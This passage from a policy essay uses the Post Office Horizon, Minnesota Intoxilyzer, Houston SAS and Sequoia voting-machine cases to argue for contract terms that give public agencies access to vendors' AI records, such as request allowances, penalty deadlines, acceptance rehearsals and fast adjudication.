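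The effect on prosecutions is harder to measure. In 2004 Utting worried mainly that cases would collapse, because defence lawyers had learned to ask for the data. Fujitsu acknowledges that several Post Office witnesses told the inquiry the limits had affected their investigations and prosecutions. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Post Office relied on management data in disputes with subpostmasters instead of spending time and money to get audit data from Fujitsu. The High Court judge in an earlier civil case had called the audit data "the best evidence available" and saw no sensible reason not to consult it in such a dispute. The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed 39 convictions and dismissed three other appeals.

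The limits on queries can't explain all of this. An organisation determined to find the truth would have bought more queries, and the High Court judge thought the Post Office's lack of interest in investigating bordered on fear of what it might find. The limits probably did most of their harm because staff learned not to ask. The inquiry may settle how much the limits mattered, but Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that the volumes covering these events were still some months from being finished.

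The extracts also had faults. In 2004 Fujitsu found that operator errors had left gaps in the logs for several branches, and in one of those cases the Post Office had already won a conviction. Patterson says that Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 requests for data since November 2002 but could not investigate the reliability of the data it supplied for each one. He also could not confirm that the data alone was enough for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon was working properly. An AI agency that receives a spreadsheet of data chosen by the vendor could likewise be unable to tell whether the system is working, so it should be able to ask for the raw logs as well.

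### Minnesota sues its own supplier

Minnesota's police tested drivers with the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath tester from the Kentucky company CMI. Lori Swanson's *Intoxilyzers* recounts how the driver Dale Underdahl asked for the machine's source code in 2006 to find out whether the code had affected his result. A county court granted the request, and the state asked a higher court to block the order.

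The state argued that the breathalyzer's source code was confidential and that the state had no right to it. According to a news report reposted under the title *Minnesota Defendant wins breathalyzer source code*, the Minnesota Supreme Court concluded in July 2007 that the code belonged to Minnesota under the wording of the contract, and suggested that the state must do whatever it took to enforce the contract. The state then missed the deadline for producing the code.

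Minnesota sued CMI, its supplier, in federal court in 2008 after the company called the code a trade secret and declined to hand it over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minnesota, State of v. CMI of Kentucky, Inc* (2009) explains that state judges had disagreed about whether drivers could examine the code, and that the state sued to get it for them. MPR News' *Judge in Minn. denies Intoxilyzer settlement* (2009) reported that Judge Donovan Frank refused to approve the first settlement. One of his concerns was that reviewers would have to travel to Kentucky.

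He approved a second settlement in July 2009. MPR News' *Judge approves breathalyzer settlement* (2009) reported that it let people in Minnesota read the code in a printed, hardbound book, but the full electronic version stayed at CMI's headquarters in Kentucky. CMI also agreed to give the state $50,000 for experts to defend the code against challenges, according to the law blog post *Minnesota and CMI reach agreement on release of Intoxilyzer source code* (2009). People can't run code from a bound book or search it by computer, so anyone who wanted to test the code still had to go to Kentucky.

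By then, Underdahl's request had led to three years of litigation, and the reviews had hardly begun. When the courts examined the evidence, they mostly found the machine reliable, and in 2012 the Minnesota Supreme Court let prosecutors keep using its results. CMI could have had that endorsement much earlier if it had opened the code to review at the start.

The state had little leverage because it already owned the machines and its police depended on them. It had also spent a year arguing against its own contract right. An agency that buys AI could do the same if a citizen asks for records that might embarrass both the agency and its vendor. The contract's list of records should therefore also specify the format and place of access, and let the agency give the records to a court under a confidentiality order. The vendor will find it harder to claim that records are trade secrets after it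 has agreed to hand them over.

### Agencies with nothing to enforce

Minnesota at least had a contract clause to argue about. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman, 2018) examined how much public agencies knew about the predictive programs they used. Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 open records requests in 23 states, covering six programs used for purposes such as predicting crime or assessing defendants before trial. They asked for information that would show what policy judgments each program contained, and how fair and useful it was.

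Of the agencies that Brauneis and Goodman asked, only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which owned its model for screening reports of child abuse, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. Some agencies cited trade secrets, often too broadly, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that a bigger obstacle was the lack of useful records. Many agencies had neither written any nor obtained them from the vendor.

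A records request may not reveal everything an agency knows, since officials may withhold documents. A later article, *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), found that officials regularly rely on exemptions from records laws when people ask about such technology. But an agency that had obtained a validation study would usually have had some reason to publicize it. More likely, nobody had asked for one when signing the contract.

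Houston's school district bought teacher ratings from the software company SAS and treated low ratings as grounds for dismissal. SAS estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, but kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the ratings or pay anyone else to. Correcting one teacher's rating would have meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' ratings.

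The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court ruled that the secrecy could violate the teachers' right to due process. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything, writing that if the policy was unlawful, the proper remedy was to overturn it and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled a few months later and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they couldn't verify.

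SAS was entitled to keep its method secret because its contract didn't require disclosure. The district lost the use it had paid for. A benefits office that refuses claims using a model it can't check runs the same legal risk, and the vendor would still collect its fee. Before awarding a contract, the office should ask its lawyers which records it would need to defend a single decision in court, and make access to those records a condition of purchase.

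### A licence that kept testers out

A buyer may have a product in its own building and still be unable to let anyone examine it. In New Jersey's February 2008 presidential primary, election clerks found Sequoia voting machines whose printed turnout totals for each party didn't match the votes cast. Sequoia blamed poll workers for pressing the wrong buttons. The Union County clerk planned to send a machine to Edward Felten and Andrew Appel, two computer scientists at Princeton.

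In March a Sequoia executive emailed the two academics to say that the test would breach the county's licence, and that the company had hired lawyers to stop any "non-compliant analysis". Felten published the email on the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. The county dropped its plan, so no court decided whether the licence prohibited the test. The warning was enough to stop it, as it usually will be when a small public office and two academics would have to pay for their own defence.

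Appel instead got access through a lawsuit that voters had already brought against the state over the machines. The judge ordered the state to let the voters' experts examine the machines and their source code. In October 2008, Appel's team reported that programming errors had caused the mismatched totals, and that someone with access to a machine could replace its vote-counting program in about seven minutes.

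GSA's AI clause overrides a vendor's terms of service, which would help an agency in the county's position. It might not reassure an outside tester, who has no contract with the vendor and may have accepted those same terms to open an account. Because Sequoia threatened the researchers as well as the county, the vendor's written exemption for named testers should also bar lawsuits against them, and the contract should let those testers enforce the exemption.

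### Remedies and what limits them

An agency loses leverage as it comes to rely on a vendor's service, as the Pentagon found when it needed data for the F-35. Before signing, however, the vendor can still decline the sale. Diebold left North Carolina after the state demanded more software in escrow than the company said it could supply. A good remedy therefore has to be mild enough for a vendor to accept in advance and easy enough for a dependent agency to use.

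**A free allowance of requests** deals most directly with the Post Office's problem. The agency can base the allowance on the number of disputes it expects. If it makes 50,000 decisions a year and people contest 1% of them, it needs at least 500 requests for records, plus some for its own checks. Beyond the allowance, the vendor should charge a price fixed before award, with no limit on the number of requests. The staff who will make the requests should approve the allowance, because at the Post Office the department that saved money was not the one that ran short. Vendors reasonably fear being swamped, and the fee for extra requests addresses this. An agency that receives its own copy of the logs as they are made will need to request much less.

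**Response deadlines** need penalties. Fujitsu's targets were fairly quick: seven working days for a query covering up to 14 days, and 14 working days for a longer one. But Boardman's document attaches no damages to them, and the target lapsed if the employee handling the query was away in court. An AI contract could require logs within two working days and training records within ten, and deduct 1% of the monthly fee for each day of delay, up to 20%. The deduction should come off the invoice automatically, because an official who depends on the vendor for tomorrow's work will hesitate to start a formal claim over a late file. A vendor should get extra time for an unusually large request if it promptly says it needs it.

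**A rehearsal before acceptance** would have exposed several of these failures while the buyer could still walk away. The agency makes one real request for each kind of record in the contract, and its outside examiner logs in and runs a test. The agency should also check the vendor's logs against its own. Suppose it keeps copies of 200 requests it has sent to the service and asks the vendor for the matching entries. If the vendor's extracts omit 2% of entries at random, the agency has a 98% chance of noticing at least one gap. Two people working for two weeks would cost about $19,000 at the staff rate assumed for escrow. Acceptance of the service should depend on the rehearsal, because an agency in a hurry will want to skip it and a vendor that can provide what it promised loses little by taking part.

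**Withholding payment** suits a subscription better than it would have suited Minnesota's breath testers, because the agency pays as it goes. On a $2 million annual contract, it might hold back 10%, or $200,000, until the vendor restores access. This is easier to accept than a fine because the vendor gets the money once it complies. But a leading developer might barely notice the sum, and if the offer has no minimum purchase, there may be little to withhold. If the agency buys through a reseller, the reseller bears the loss unless it can pass it on to the developer that has the records. The contract must also bar the vendor from cutting off the service during the dispute, or an agency that depends on the service won't dare to withhold anything.

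**A fast decision on disputes** would have helped Minnesota most. Under British construction law, either party to most building contracts can refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide it. Both sides must comply with the decision at once, but either can still go to court afterwards. The parties to an AI contract could adopt a similar process and, before award, name a technically qualified adjudicator. The adjudicator would read the disputed files in confidence and decide whether the agency's examiner may see them. If the vendor wins, the files go no further than the adjudicator, which protects a genuine secret. But the vendor has to trust the adjudicator, because once the examiner has seen a training method, a later court victory can't undo the disclosure. US agencies can agree to binding arbitration only under certain conditions, so their lawyers should check what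 form of decision they may accept.

Suspension is the strongest threat and the hardest to carry out. GSA can suspend use and claim removal costs of up to 25% of the order, but these rights are little help to an agency that can't work without the product. The Post Office could hardly have switched Horizon off in all its branches over a late audit query. It kept the system running even after the scandal. The *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, worth £40 million according to Computer Weekly, prolonged the 1999 contract to March 2026.

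Suspending one use of a model is more credible. An agency that can't get the records behind a model's advice on benefit claims can stop using it for those claims but still use it to draft letters. The contract should allow this without a penalty or minimum charge, and the agency should keep a second model or enough trained staff ready for the affected work. Following the Houston settlement, it can also refuse to make any decision against a person based on an output it can't check. The agency can adopt that rule without the vendor's consent, and it protects the public even when every other remedy has failed. However, staff will have to redo the work by hand, which will take time.

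A vendor that dislikes these terms can refuse to sell, and a small agency may have to give some of them up. The agency doesn't have to make every term compulsory. *Transparency’s AI Problem* proposes that governments weigh vendors' commitments to openness alongside the price of their bids. A vendor that won't release training records could then still compete, but it would have to be cheaper or better. The rehearsal and the allowance of requests should stay compulsory, because they place little burden on an honest vendor. If no vendor will accept those two terms, the agency finds out before it depends on any of them, and it can avoid using the model for decisions that the agency may one day have to explain.
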